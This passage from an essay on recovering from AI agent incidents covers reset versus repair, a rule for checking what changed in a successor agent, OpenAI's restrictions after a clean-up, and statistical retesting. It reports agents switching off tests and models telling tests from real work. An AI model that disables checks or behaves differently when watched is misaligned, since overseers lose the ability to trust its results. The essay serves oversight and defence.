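The distinction matters because saying "we reset the agent" can hide that nobody repaired anything. People could truthfully have called OpenAI's first clean-up a thorough reset, even though the same model went back to the same tasks.

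Older methods of frequent recovery didn't have to make this distinction. Castro and Liskov's replicas restarted from a protected copy of their software, and the designers could assume that the copy was sound and that any trouble had come from outside. An agent's protected copy includes its weights and instructions, and the trouble may have started there, in which case even a perfect restoration would bring the problem back.

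A routine reset doesn't usually need a repair. If yesterday's forty agents behaved well, the operator has good reason to start today's from the same state. Repair is worth considering when an agent has done something its operator wouldn't want repeated.

### Rewriting the fourth rule

For agents, the rule should be:

*Before resuming, decide what has changed about the successor, and whether that change reaches the likely source of the old agent's aim.*

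If nothing has changed, staff should expect the old behaviour at about the old rate. That may be acceptable for a minor fault, if somebody has decided to accept it. For a serious fault, the company should find the likely source in the table and change it. If several sources are plausible, it can change several at once to get back to work safely, then test them separately in a closed environment to learn which one caused the fault.

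OpenAI adopted something like this after its second clean-up. It moved the affected versions of its internal research model into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. It now decides case by case whether a model may resume a particular kind of work, and sets conditions on the environment, network access, instructions, monitoring and review. It also didn't let less risky cybersecurity tests restart automatically.

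Staff should also test whether the repair worked. If the old agent switched off tests in one run out of ten, the company can give the repaired successor the same situation 30 times. If the rate were still one in ten, all 30 runs would be clean only about 4% of the time. Detecting rarer behaviour takes far more runs. Because models can often distinguish a test from real work, a successor that passes should still start with limited access and get more only after it has done some ordinary work without trouble.
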